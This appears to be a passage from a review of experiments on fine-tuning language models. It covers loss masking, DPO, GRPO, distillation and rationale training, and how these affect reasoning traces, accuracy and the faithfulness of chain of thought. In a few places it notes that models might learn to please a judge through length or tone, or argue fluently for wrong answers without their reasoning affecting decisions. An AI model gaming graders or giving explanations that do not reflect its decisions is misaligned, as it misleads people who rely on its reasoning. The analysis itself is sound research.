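The anchored method recovered at least 70% of the lost net win rate on every dataset and raised two models slightly above the base model. Accuracy was the same as or slightly higher than after answer-only training. The largest increase, 3.4 points on AQuA-RAT, is comparable to the reported margins of about 3 points on each figure.

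Anchoring added most on AQuA-RAT and LogiQA, where the model often chose wrongly and plain ranking therefore often picked bad responses as winners. It added only 2.1 points on OpenBookQA, where nearly 93% of the pairs came from questions the model always got right. Villa-Arenas and colleagues present this pattern as support for treating the three cases differently. The pattern is consistent with that view, but it comes from only four datasets.

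On LogiQA, anchoring raised the share of explanations that the judge considered better than the base model's from 14.7% to 26.6%, and reduced the share it considered worse from 45.6% to 19.7%. On AQuA-RAT, the share considered better rose by only 1.3 points, and most of the improvement came from explanations that went from worse to tied.

This recovery is less certain than the original decline. Answer-only training used no judge, so it did not optimise for higher or lower grades. The preference training rewarded high grades from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and a larger Llama model then graded the result with the same criteria. If both judges favour long explanations or a particular tone, the model could have learned to produce these features without explaining any better.

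The experiment also lacks a control that applies DPO to a model with no answer-only training. If DPO alone would raise the base model's net win rate on ARC-Challenge to +25, the anchored model's +3.3 would mean that much of the damage remained and that DPO had offset it with a separate improvement. If DPO alone would give only +3, the damage would be gone. Villa-Arenas and colleagues write that the aligned models partly inherit the decline, but they can't measure how much without this control.

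Even so, the plain-ranking results are evidence against a severe loss of ability. In that method, every winning explanation came from the fine-tuned model itself, and choosing among them was enough to bring the ARC-Challenge result from −26.4 to −3.2. The model must still have written some explanations about as good as the base model's, as displacement and task inference predict. Mild drift is also possible, because a model whose explanations have all become slightly worse can still improve by writing its better ones more often.

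The repair was also probably too small to have rebuilt an ability from nothing. The DPO stage ran for 2,600 updates, compared with about 417 for answer-only training on AQuA-RAT, but its learning rate was one hundredth as large. With an optimiser such as AdamW, how far the weights can move depends mainly on the learning rate and the number of updates, so the DPO stage could move them only about a sixteenth as far as answer-only training.

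### Leaving the empty trace out of the loss

Twist and colleagues tried to prevent the damage instead of repairing it. They gave every chemistry example an empty reasoning block before its response, and then used loss masking, which gives each token a weight *m*ₜ of 1 or 0:

*L* = −Σₜ *m*ₜ log *π*(*y*ₜ | *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁).

In one version, the empty reasoning trace has a loss weight of 0, and the model trains on the prompt and the response. In the other, the prompt also has a weight of 0, so the model trains only on the response. The model still reads the masked tokens in both versions, so it learns how to respond after an empty trace without being trained to produce one.

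The table shows percentages at the end of training. The unmasked runs used the same text, with the empty block included in the loss.

| Model and test | Valid traces, nothing masked | Block masked | Block and prompt masked | Accuracy, nothing masked | Block masked | Block and prompt masked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 0 | 81.4 | 83.0 | 54.1 | 42.8 | 45.1 |
| Nemotron-7B, chemistry | 0 | 75.4 | 82.0 | 51.4 | 44.3 | 50.0 |
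| Llama-R1-8B, chemistry | 70.9 | 61.7 | 53.7 | 43.2 | 41.8 | 38.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 61.5 | 61.9 | 71.3 | 22.9 | 20.7 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 60.2 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 79.5 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| Nemotron-7B, GSM8K | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 93.0 | 94.7 | 92.6 |
| Llama-R1-8B, GSM8K | 100 | 100 | 99.0 | 70.1 | 71.7 | 77.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B, GSM8K | 79.7 | 69.3 | 52.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 | 49.8 |

For Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, masking a few tokens raised the rate of valid chemistry traces from zero to between 75% and 83%, above both models' rate of 73% before training. The training data contained the same explanations and answers in every run. This is the clearest evidence for displacement from these experiments, because the mask removes only the reward for closing the trace where reasoning would have begun.

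The same explanation applies to the runs without any reasoning markers, in which both models also lost all their chemistry traces. In those runs, the response started where the trace would have opened. In the masked runs, the response starts after the empty block, so it doesn't compete with the opening of a trace.

Qwen3-8B's chemistry accuracy was 9 to 11 points lower with masking than without it. Nearly all of this gap comes from unfinished traces, which made up 18.2% of responses with the block masked and 16.2% with the prompt masked as well, and all scored zero. When the model wrote a valid trace, it was right 52.5% and 54.1% of the time, respectively, about as often as the unmasked model that answered without one. The masked model had apparently learned about as much chemistry, but on some questions, probably the harder ones, it never reached an answer.

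Masking didn't help Llama-R1-8B keep its chemistry traces. The model kept more of them with an empty block and no mask than with either mask, though both masks preserved far more than its default format, in which it lost almost all of them.

Masking also didn't fully protect the quality of that model's reasoning. On GSM8K, Llama-R1-8B wrote a valid trace almost every time with either mask, but its accuracy fell from 85.9% before training to 71.7% with one mask and 77.5% with the other. As in the unmasked run, this suggests drift.

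Masking failed on Olmo-3-7B. On GSM8K, training with the mask produced fewer valid traces than training on the same text without it, and all the invalid traces were unfinished. The mask may have caused this by removing the model's practice in writing the closing marker, but training on full traces, which also contain that marker, didn't help Olmo either. Twist and colleagues suggest that Olmo's earlier reinforcement learning may interact badly with later SFT, but they did not test this.

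Masking both the block and the prompt gave Olmo-3-7B its best final chemistry accuracy among these runs, 31.8%, but the same setting seriously harmed results on another test. A developer would have to run both tests before relying on it.

Single runs with Qwen3-14B on chemistry, and with Qwen3-8B on mathematics and code, gave broadly the same result as the main Qwen3-8B runs. With either mask, the models learned the new task, and valid traces remained common in most tests. None of these experiments shows whether masking would work as well when the response is a bare answer.

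### Training only the decision that follows the reasoning

Mendi and Bent used a different mask, which fills the trace instead of leaving it empty. The base Qwen3-8B first reasoned about each conversation in its own words. The researchers kept the traces that ended in the right decision, put them into the training text, and computed the loss on the decision alone. For a conversation *x*, a trace *c* and a decision *d*, the loss is

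−log *π*(*d* | *x*, *c*),

whereas ordinary training on decisions uses −log *π*(*d* | *x*). The model never has to produce a decision where it would have started to reason.

After this training, the model still reasoned on about 99% of test cases. Displacement predicts this result. But the decisions were worse than before training, by an amount that depended on how often speaking was the right choice in the training data:

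| Training data | Cases that call for speaking (%) | Macro-F1 with reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (base model) | – | 0.536 |
| Same mix as the test | 13 | 0.455 |
| More speaking | 38 | 0.372 |
| Balanced | 50 | 0.357 |

Mendi and Bent argue that the model could still tell the two kinds of moment apart but had become too ready to speak. After training on the balanced mix, its AUROC was 0.66 (95% interval 0.58 to 0.74), against 0.637 for the base model. That supports their view for the balanced mix but doesn't explain the matched one, where macro-F1 fell by 0.081 although the proportions were right. They describe performance there as stable in the main text, which is hard to reconcile with the figure in their appendix. They didn't measure AUROC for that run, so it is unclear whether the model got worse at telling the moments apart or only shifted its threshold.

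The method couldn't teach the model much because of how it selected traces. On the 400 test decisions, the base model with reasoning was wrong 106 times, and those errors included 22 of the 38 moments when it should have spoken. If the training conversations were similar, the filter discarded about a quarter of all cases and more than half of those in which the model should have spoken. The model practised decisions it could already make and saw no examples of reasoning that would correct its mistakes.

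Keeping a reasoning trace in the training text also doesn't ensure that the model uses it. The loss falls just as well if the model predicts the decision directly from the conversation and ignores the reasoning in between. Frequent reasoning after this training is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning still affects the decision.

### Rewarding decisions reached by reasoning

Reinforcement learning avoids the filter because the model can try new reasoning and receive a reward when that reasoning leads to the right decision. Mendi and Bent used GRPO on the base model with reasoning turned on and drew eight samples per conversation. The model learns nothing from a group of samples that all make the same choice.

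All eight samples chose the same action in about 15 of every 16 groups. If each sample picks the model's preferred action 99.2% of the time, all eight agree with probability 0.992⁸, or about 94%. The run covered 16 conversations at each of 150 steps, or 2,400 groups in all, so the model learned from only about 150 of them.

The researchers then raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.0 to make the samples more varied, doubled the group size to 16 and trained for 250 steps. Only about 3 of 16 groups now lacked a signal, and they estimate that the usable gradient grew five- to tenfold. Performance still levelled off in the same range. Unanimous groups therefore can't fully explain why the first runs failed, although the paper's main text presents them as the cause. The comparison used 60 held-out cases, too few to detect a modest gain.

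Rewards could still change the model's behavior. In a single run, the model lost half a point whenever it wrongly stayed silent. After this training, it missed 15.8% of the moments that called for speaking, compared with 57.9% for the base model, and it wrote out its reasoning every time. But it also spoke at 79.0% of the moments that called for silence. Averaged over the two kinds of moment, it was right about 53% of the time, compared with 59% for the base model.

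They also tried to reward faithfulness directly. A right decision earned 1 point, or 1.3 if cutting the reasoning short would have changed it. This bonus didn't make the decisions depend more on the reasoning. Mendi and Bent suggest that a model can earn the bonus by depending on the presence of a reasoning trace instead of its content. This explanation is likely, because cutting the base model's reasoning short mostly changed decisions to stay silent into decisions to speak, so the bonus would have gone mainly to correct decisions to stay silent.

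The model's stated reasons for speaking matched the situation more often after training. They fell into the correct one of five categories 37.8% of the time in the base model, 42.5% after training for accuracy, and 47.4% with the faithfulness bonus. A more accurate description of the conversation is useful to a reader, but it doesn't show that the model based its decision on that description.

These runs are weaker evidence about the cause of the decline than the masking experiments, because they started from the base model rather than trying to repair one damaged by answer-only training. They do show that a model can keep reasoning when it is trained on right and wrong decisions, as long as the training samples include the reasoning. This fits displacement and is hard to reconcile with the idea that any training on decisions suppresses explanation.

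### Showing the model the answer

Neither the filtered traces nor the unanimous groups give a model guidance on questions it always gets wrong. Several methods from 2026 address this by showing the model the answer and letting it write the reasoning, much as the anchored method does for such questions.

Shenfeld and colleagues use one model in two roles. The student sees only the question *x* and writes its own response. The teacher is the same model with a demonstration *c*, such as a correct response, added to its prompt. Training reduces the difference between their predictions for each word of the student's response, which in its basic form is

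*D*( *π*(· | *x*) ‖ *π*(· | *x*, *c*) ),

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. On the spoon question, the student might begin by explaining why cotton lets heat through. The teacher, which has seen that the answer is the spoon, would give more probability to words about metal, and the student would move towards those. The student's explanation is part of the loss, and no bare answer pushes it aside.

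In a test on choosing software tools, the model solved 42% of tasks alone and 100% after seeing a demonstration. The second figure proves little because the demonstration contains the solution, but the researchers also read 50 of the teacher's reasoning traces and judged all of them valid. The teacher also stayed closer to the base model than a model trained with ordinary SFT did (a divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26). That should limit how far the trained student's explanations drift, though the researchers didn't grade them.

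*On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) reports that the contents of the teacher's prompt determine how much the trained model reasons. Keeping the model's own reasoning trace in the prompt let the reasoning grow longer during training and gave the highest accuracy. A developer who shows the teacher only a short answer might therefore produce a model that reasons less.

A simpler approach is to fine-tune a model on its own solutions. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), training Qwen3-4B on the worked solutions supplied with GSM8K lowered its accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on its own solutions raised it to 94.6%. The supplied solutions contain reasoning, so missing explanations can't account for the drop. Training on an unfamiliar style of reasoning may also lower accuracy, an effect closer to drift than to displacement.

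Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, trains a second model to read a question and its answer and write reasoning that could have led to that answer. At first this inverse model tended to ignore the answer, so Korman added a penalty for when it didn't assign sufficiently higher probability to reasoning that led to a right answer than to reasoning that led to a wrong one. The original model then trains only on those of the inverse model's traces from which it can reach the correct answer itself.

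The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. Korman took Qwen3-0.6B after reinforcement learning had stopped improving it and looked at the puzzles it solved at most a quarter of the time. The inverse method raised its success rate on these from 8% to 19%. More reinforcement learning on the same new puzzles raised it to 23%, but required fresh samples at every step. Training on the model's own correct solutions did worse than the inverse method on the hard puzzles, for the same reason that training on Mendi and Bent's filtered traces helped so little.

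Countdown suits this method unusually well because the answer is a complete arithmetic expression, which reveals most of the solution. A GSM8K answer is a single number, and the original model reached the right answer from one inverse trace on only 15% of hard GSM8K problems, compared with 45% in Countdown. The letter of a multiple-choice option would reveal even less, although the option's full wording, such as "a steel spoon in a cafeteria", gives the inverse model information it can use to build an explanation.

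Mendi and Bent avoided all reasoning written with the answer in view because they considered it a justification after the fact. Korman's results show that such reasoning can still help a model solve problems unaided. But accuracy can't show whether it also teaches a model to argue for answers it reached in some other way. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a model on reasoning written before the answer was known and another on reasoning written afterwards, using the same questions, and then compare how often each copy changes its answer when its reasoning is cut or replaced with filler.

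## Experiments that train on written explanations

If missing explanations cause the decline, the obvious remedy is to add explanations to the training targets, so that every word of the reasoning contributes to the loss. In the experiments below, this made models' explanations resemble human ones and preserved the reasoning traces of three of the four models, but it made dementia predictions much less accurate when the model had to explain first. Most of these studies measured the models' answers, and none of the results below comes from people or a judge model grading the trained models' explanations.

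### Learning from people's reasons

In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) fine-tuned models on people's decisions about whether to bend a rule. In one scenario, a friend wants flour for a birthday cake and has said not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs $10.01. Of the people who saw that price, 92.3% bought the flour, while off-the-shelf models usually refused.

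The researchers collected a yes-or-no decision and a reason from 303 people in each of ten scenarios. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash on each scenario. Some training targets contained only "Yes" or "No", while others also included the person's reason and averaged about 18 words. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the models' and the people's refusal rates.

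| Model | Before fine-tuning | Decisions only | Decisions and reasons |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 42.6 | 29.3 (303 examples) | 15.9 (50 examples) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 16.2 (303 examples) | 21.9 (303 examples) |

DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that training on explanations was critical, but only the GPT-4o results support this. Gemini came closer to human decisions when trained on decisions alone. The Gemini comparison is also better controlled, because both conditions used the same people and all ten scenarios. OpenAI's platform rejected many of the training sets, so the GPT-4o results cover only four scenarios for training on decisions alone and five for training on decisions with reasons.

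The models trained on reasons also moved closer to people's decisions in scenarios they hadn't trained on. The remaining gap there was 23.6 points for GPT-4o and 15.8 for Gemini. Oddly, Gemini's gap was smaller than on the scenarios it had trained on. This may be because the researchers pooled the refusal rates of the ten Gemini models before comparing them with people's, as they did in a related test. Errors in opposite directions would then have partly cancelled.

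To compare the explanations themselves, the researchers turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each scenario, they averaged the human and model embeddings separately and measured the cosine similarity between the two averages. After fine-tuning, the similarity was between 0.99 and 1 in every scenario.

This shows that the models learned to write the kind of explanations people write, but comparing averages can miss serious faults. Suppose half the people buy the flour because it's only a penny more, and half refuse because they want to stick to their limit. If a model attached each reason to the opposite decision, its explanations would have almost the same average embedding as the people's, though none of them would make sense. Comparing the model's explanations only with those of people who made the same decision would catch this.

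In the training text, the reason always came after the decision. A model that follows this format can't use its explanation to decide, so any benefit from training on the reasons must have come from changes to its weights.

### Reasoning traces from a larger model

Twist and colleagues fine-tuned four models on chemistry examples that explained each answer in the visible response, but Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B still stopped producing any reasoning traces for chemistry. The researchers therefore also tried distillation, which means training a model on the output of another, usually larger one. They had GPT-5-mini write a reasoning trace for every chemistry example and fine-tuned the same four models on the examples with these traces added.

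With these traces in the training text, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B wrote valid traces on chemistry more often than they did with either kind of loss masking. Llama-R1-8B wrote a valid trace almost every time on chemistry, mathematics and programming. An explanation in the training data therefore helps preserve the trace much more if it appears where the model is supposed to reason.

Qwen3-8B's best chemistry accuracy was higher with distillation (55%) than with masking (44% to 47%), while Nemotron-7B's was higher with masking (51% or 56%) than with distillation (49%). Each test had only 256 questions, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

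Fine-tuning Olmo-3-7B on GPT-5-mini's traces reduced its rate of valid traces more than fine-tuning it without any traces. The rate fell from 83.6% to 24% on chemistry and from 99.6% to 22% on GSM8K. Fine-tuning without traces left it at about 60% on chemistry and 45% or 80% on GSM8K, depending on the format. A lack of reasoning in the training data can't explain the larger drop, since the distilled data contained plenty of reasoning.

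Distillation also requires access to a capable teacher model, and a developer may not be able to send private data to one. The number of valid traces doesn't show whether the models' answers depended on those traces.

### Why random words also helped

In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) found that training on explanations consistently improved accuracy, but that meaningless text produced part of the same gain. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B to score conversations for naturalness, comprehensiveness and staying on topic. No public dataset had suitable explanations, so they had three other models generate scores and explanations. One of the three, Mixtral 8x7B, then merged the explanations into one per conversation.

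The experiments covered each of the three qualities on six datasets, which gives 18 comparisons. In all 18, the model trained on scores and explanations had a lower loss on the test scores than the model trained on scores alone. The score-only models often began to overfit after one pass through the data, while the models trained on both stayed stable.

The researchers then replaced the explanations with random words. The table gives the mean squared error in the naturalness scores after one pass, averaged over seven test sets, one of which consists of 500 conversations that human experts had scored.

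| Text added to the score in training | Average error | Reduction compared with score only |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.0179 | – |
| Random dictionary words | 0.0168 | 6% |
| Random words from all the explanations | 0.0154 | 14% |
| Random words from explanations with the same score | 0.0150 | 16% |
| Real explanations | 0.0124 | 31% |

Training on random words from explanations with the same score produced about half the benefit of training on real explanations. Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra words act as regularisation, keeping the model from fitting the training scores too closely. This could happen simply because the words dilute the score's share of the loss. If the loss averages over all the target's tokens, a one-token score next to 99 tokens of text gets only 1% of the weight, so the model would memorise the scores more slowly.

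Dictionary words helped much less than words from the explanations, and on some test sets they were no better than training on scores alone. If dilution were the only cause, both would have helped equally, so the vocabulary seems to matter. A word like "repetitive" probably appears more often with low naturalness scores, so even a shuffled list of such words gives the model hints about what the score depends on. The real explanations helped more than the best random text, which suggests that sentences add something too, although the table compares single training runs.

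Two other results suggest that the details of the argument did not matter much. Explanations cut to the first 25 to 50 words worked about as well as full ones, and those opening words usually gave an overall verdict. Explanations of the scorer's confidence helped about as much as explanations of why the conversation deserved its score.

Shah and colleagues found that the models trained on explanations made less certain next-token predictions in their later layers, but usually more certain ones in the final layer. They interpret this as a sign of more thorough deliberation. The pattern could have other causes, such as practice at writing varied text. They also didn't test whether changing an explanation would change the score.

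The main results measure errors in the scores, which are poor evidence about explanation quality. A model trained on shuffled words also scored conversations more accurately, but it would presumably produce shuffled words if someone asked it to justify a score.

### Explaining first made dementia predictions worse

The strongest evidence of a downside comes from Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*. They trained models to predict from a person's health history whether doctors would record Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia within five years. The data covered 42,566 people, of whom 8,802 developed dementia. A typical history listed about 15 events, such as a stroke at 73 or a low score on a cognitive test at 70.

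The researchers gave a language model each history and its correct outcome, and had it write a rationale using only evidence in the record. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B either on the outcome alone or on the rationale followed by the outcome. AUROC here measures how well a model ranks future patients above controls.

| Training target | Average AUROC | Best AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|
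| Outcome only | 0.734 | 0.849 |
| Free-form rationale, then outcome | 0.604 | 0.698 |
| Step-by-step rationale, then outcome | 0.592 | 0.693 |

Of the 853 people in the test, the best model that wrote free-form rationales misclassified 198, while the best outcome-only model misclassified 124. The published error rates imply that 189 people developed dementia, so predicting that nobody would develop it would have produced fewer errors than the best model that wrote free-form rationales.

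Some of the drop in AUROC may have a less worrying cause. Once a model has written that dementia is likely, it will probably put nearly all its probability on "yes", which makes its risk estimates too coarse to rank one patient above another. But this can't explain the extra misclassifications.

Su and colleagues compared 504 configurations, but these came from 72 training runs, each sampled in seven ways and tested on the same 853 people. The reported *p*-values, as small as 10⁻⁵⁷, assume the results are independent, although many are related. Still, the loss appeared in both models and at every training size. Using ten times as much data raised the average AUROC by 0.065 for outcome-only training, by 0.030 with free-form rationales and by almost nothing with step-by-step ones.

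A clinical expert who reviewed a sample of the rationales gave them high marks for logic, medical accuracy and use of the patient's record, so poor rationales probably don't explain the result. When the researchers added five worked examples with rationales to the prompt of a model they had not fine-tuned, average AUROC rose from 0.563 to 0.648. They didn't try the same examples without rationales, though, so the outcomes or the format of the examples may have produced the improvement.

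A change of order was more informative. The researchers trained each model on the same free-form rationales but placed the outcome first.

| Model | Outcome only | Rationale, then outcome | Outcome, then rationale |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.782 | 0.738 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.771 | 0.676 | 0.788 |

Putting the outcome first restored the AUROC in both models, so the rationales don't harm prediction merely by being in the data. Writing out the loss helps explain why their position matters. For a history *x*, a rationale *e* and an outcome *a*, the loss with the rationale first is

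−log *π*(*e* | *x*) − log *π*(*a* | *x*, *e*),

and with the outcome first it is

−log *π*(*a* | *x*) − log *π*(*e* | *x*, *a*).

When the outcome comes first, the training loss is the outcome-only loss plus a term for the rationale. When the rationale comes first, the model predicts the outcome after reading text whose author already knew it. The first sentence of one training rationale, for example, describes a man's conditions as ones that plausibly precede dementia, which gives away the outcome. The model can then copy the outcome from the rationale, and gets little practice at working it out from the history.

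When the model is used on a new patient, it has to write that first sentence itself. Most of a rationale lists risk factors shared by controls and people who later develop dementia, so learning to write one teaches the model little about which verdict is right. If the first sentence gives the wrong verdict, the rest of the reply sticks to it. In the test, the best free-form model wrongly predicted dementia in people with high body weight, a history of smoking or slightly low cognitive scores. It also missed real cases because their records contained no explicit dementia code.

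Korman's inverse model was also given the answer when it wrote its reasoning, and that reasoning helped on a number puzzle. But a puzzle's solution follows from a correct calculation, and Korman kept only traces from which the original model could reach that solution. A history of stroke and depression doesn't determine whether someone will develop dementia, and a persuasive rationale for either outcome may be easy to write. Training on such rationales can teach the model to be persuasive without making it better at predicting.

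The loss in performance may be smaller on other tasks. When Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict heart disease and stroke, putting the rationale first lowered AUROC only from 0.669 to 0.632, in a single comparison on people from the same source. In *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Need Reasoning to Classify Dementia from Speech?* (2026), written rationales improved classification in some settings but were sometimes noisy or made up. The models' internal representations contained useful information about dementia even when the rationales were flawed, and the paper warns against treating the rationales as faithful clinical explanations without further checks.

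When the outcome comes first, the explanation is less useful for checking the prediction, because the model writes it too late to affect the prediction. Training also teaches the model to argue for whichever outcome it has just written, and it may do so just as fluently when that outcome is wrong. Su and colleagues had the expert rate the training rationales but not the ones the fine-tuned models wrote, so it is unknown whether those models explain well in either order.

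People therefore can't always follow the text that helps a model predict. Random words improved Mistral-7B's scores, while clinician-approved rationales made the Qwen models less accurate when they came first. A developer who picks training explanations by their effect on accuracy may end up with ones of little use to a reader.

### Selecting the most faithful reasoning

An earlier experiment tried to train for faithfulness directly. In *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024) had models write chains of thought, scored each one for faithfulness, and fine-tuned the models on the highest-scoring ones.

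The score comes from the early termination test. The researchers show the model more and more of its own chain and record the probability it gives to its final answer. They plot this probability against the fraction of the chain shown, and the score is the area above the curve. If the probability is 0.2 with no steps, 0.4 with half of them and 0.9 with all, the score is about 0.53. If the probabilities are instead 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9, the score is 0.15, because the model already gave its final answer a high probability with no steps shown.

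The table shows accuracy followed by faithfulness for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. The accuracy figures have standard errors of about 0.05, which suggests that each figure is based on around 100 test questions.

| Fine-tuned on | AQuA | LogiQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing (base model) | 0.43 / 0.61 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.56 / 0.23 |
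| Correct answers only | 0.43 / 0.68 | 0.44 / 0.65 | 0.75 / 0.23 |
| Its own chains, unselected | 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.42 / 0.48 | 0.51 / 0.27 |
| Its own most faithful chains | 0.43 / 0.63 | 0.45 / 0.44 | 0.55 / 0.31 |

In Ley and colleagues' experiments on TruthfulQA, training for faithfulness raised faithfulness from 0.23 to 0.31 and barely changed accuracy, which went from 0.56 to 0.55. The accuracy loss of about 20 points that they report is relative to a model trained on correct answers, which scored 0.75. The gap therefore exists mainly because the faithfulness training didn't teach the model the correct answers. Keeping only faithful chains that had reached the right answer didn't raise accuracy either (0.54), probably because the model could already answer those questions.

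More surprisingly, answer-only training gave Llama the highest faithfulness score of any method on AQuA and LogiQA, with the LogiQA score rising from 0.41 to 0.65. Lobo and colleagues found that faithfulness fell in the same model after training on MedQA and CosmosQA. Two researchers worked on both studies.

The scoring method may explain part of the disagreement. A chain scores highly whenever the model gives its final answer a low probability until late in the chain, even if the reasoning leads it away from a correct direct answer. Answer-only training can make a model's direct and reasoned answers differ more, as it did in the CosmosQA version of Llama, and that would raise the score without making the reasoning more useful. The datasets also differ, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other, but they show that answer-only training doesn't consistently reduce faithfulness,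 even within one model.

On LogiQA, GPT-3.5's faithfulness rose from 0.40 to 0.51 after training on its most faithful reasoning chains, but it also rose to 0.49 after training on unselected ones. Training on written reasoning seems to have mattered more than selecting the most faithful chains. After training on answers alone, faithfulness was 0.38 and accuracy fell from 0.47 to 0.38.

Training Llama on its own reasoning chains produced a statistically significant gain in faithfulness over the base model in only 3 of 24 comparisons, and about one significant difference would be expected by chance. GPT-3.5 had seven significant gains, six of them on LogiQA. Ley and colleagues also tried putting faithful examples in the prompt and editing the model's activations, and concluded that none of the three approaches reliably made the reasoning more faithful.
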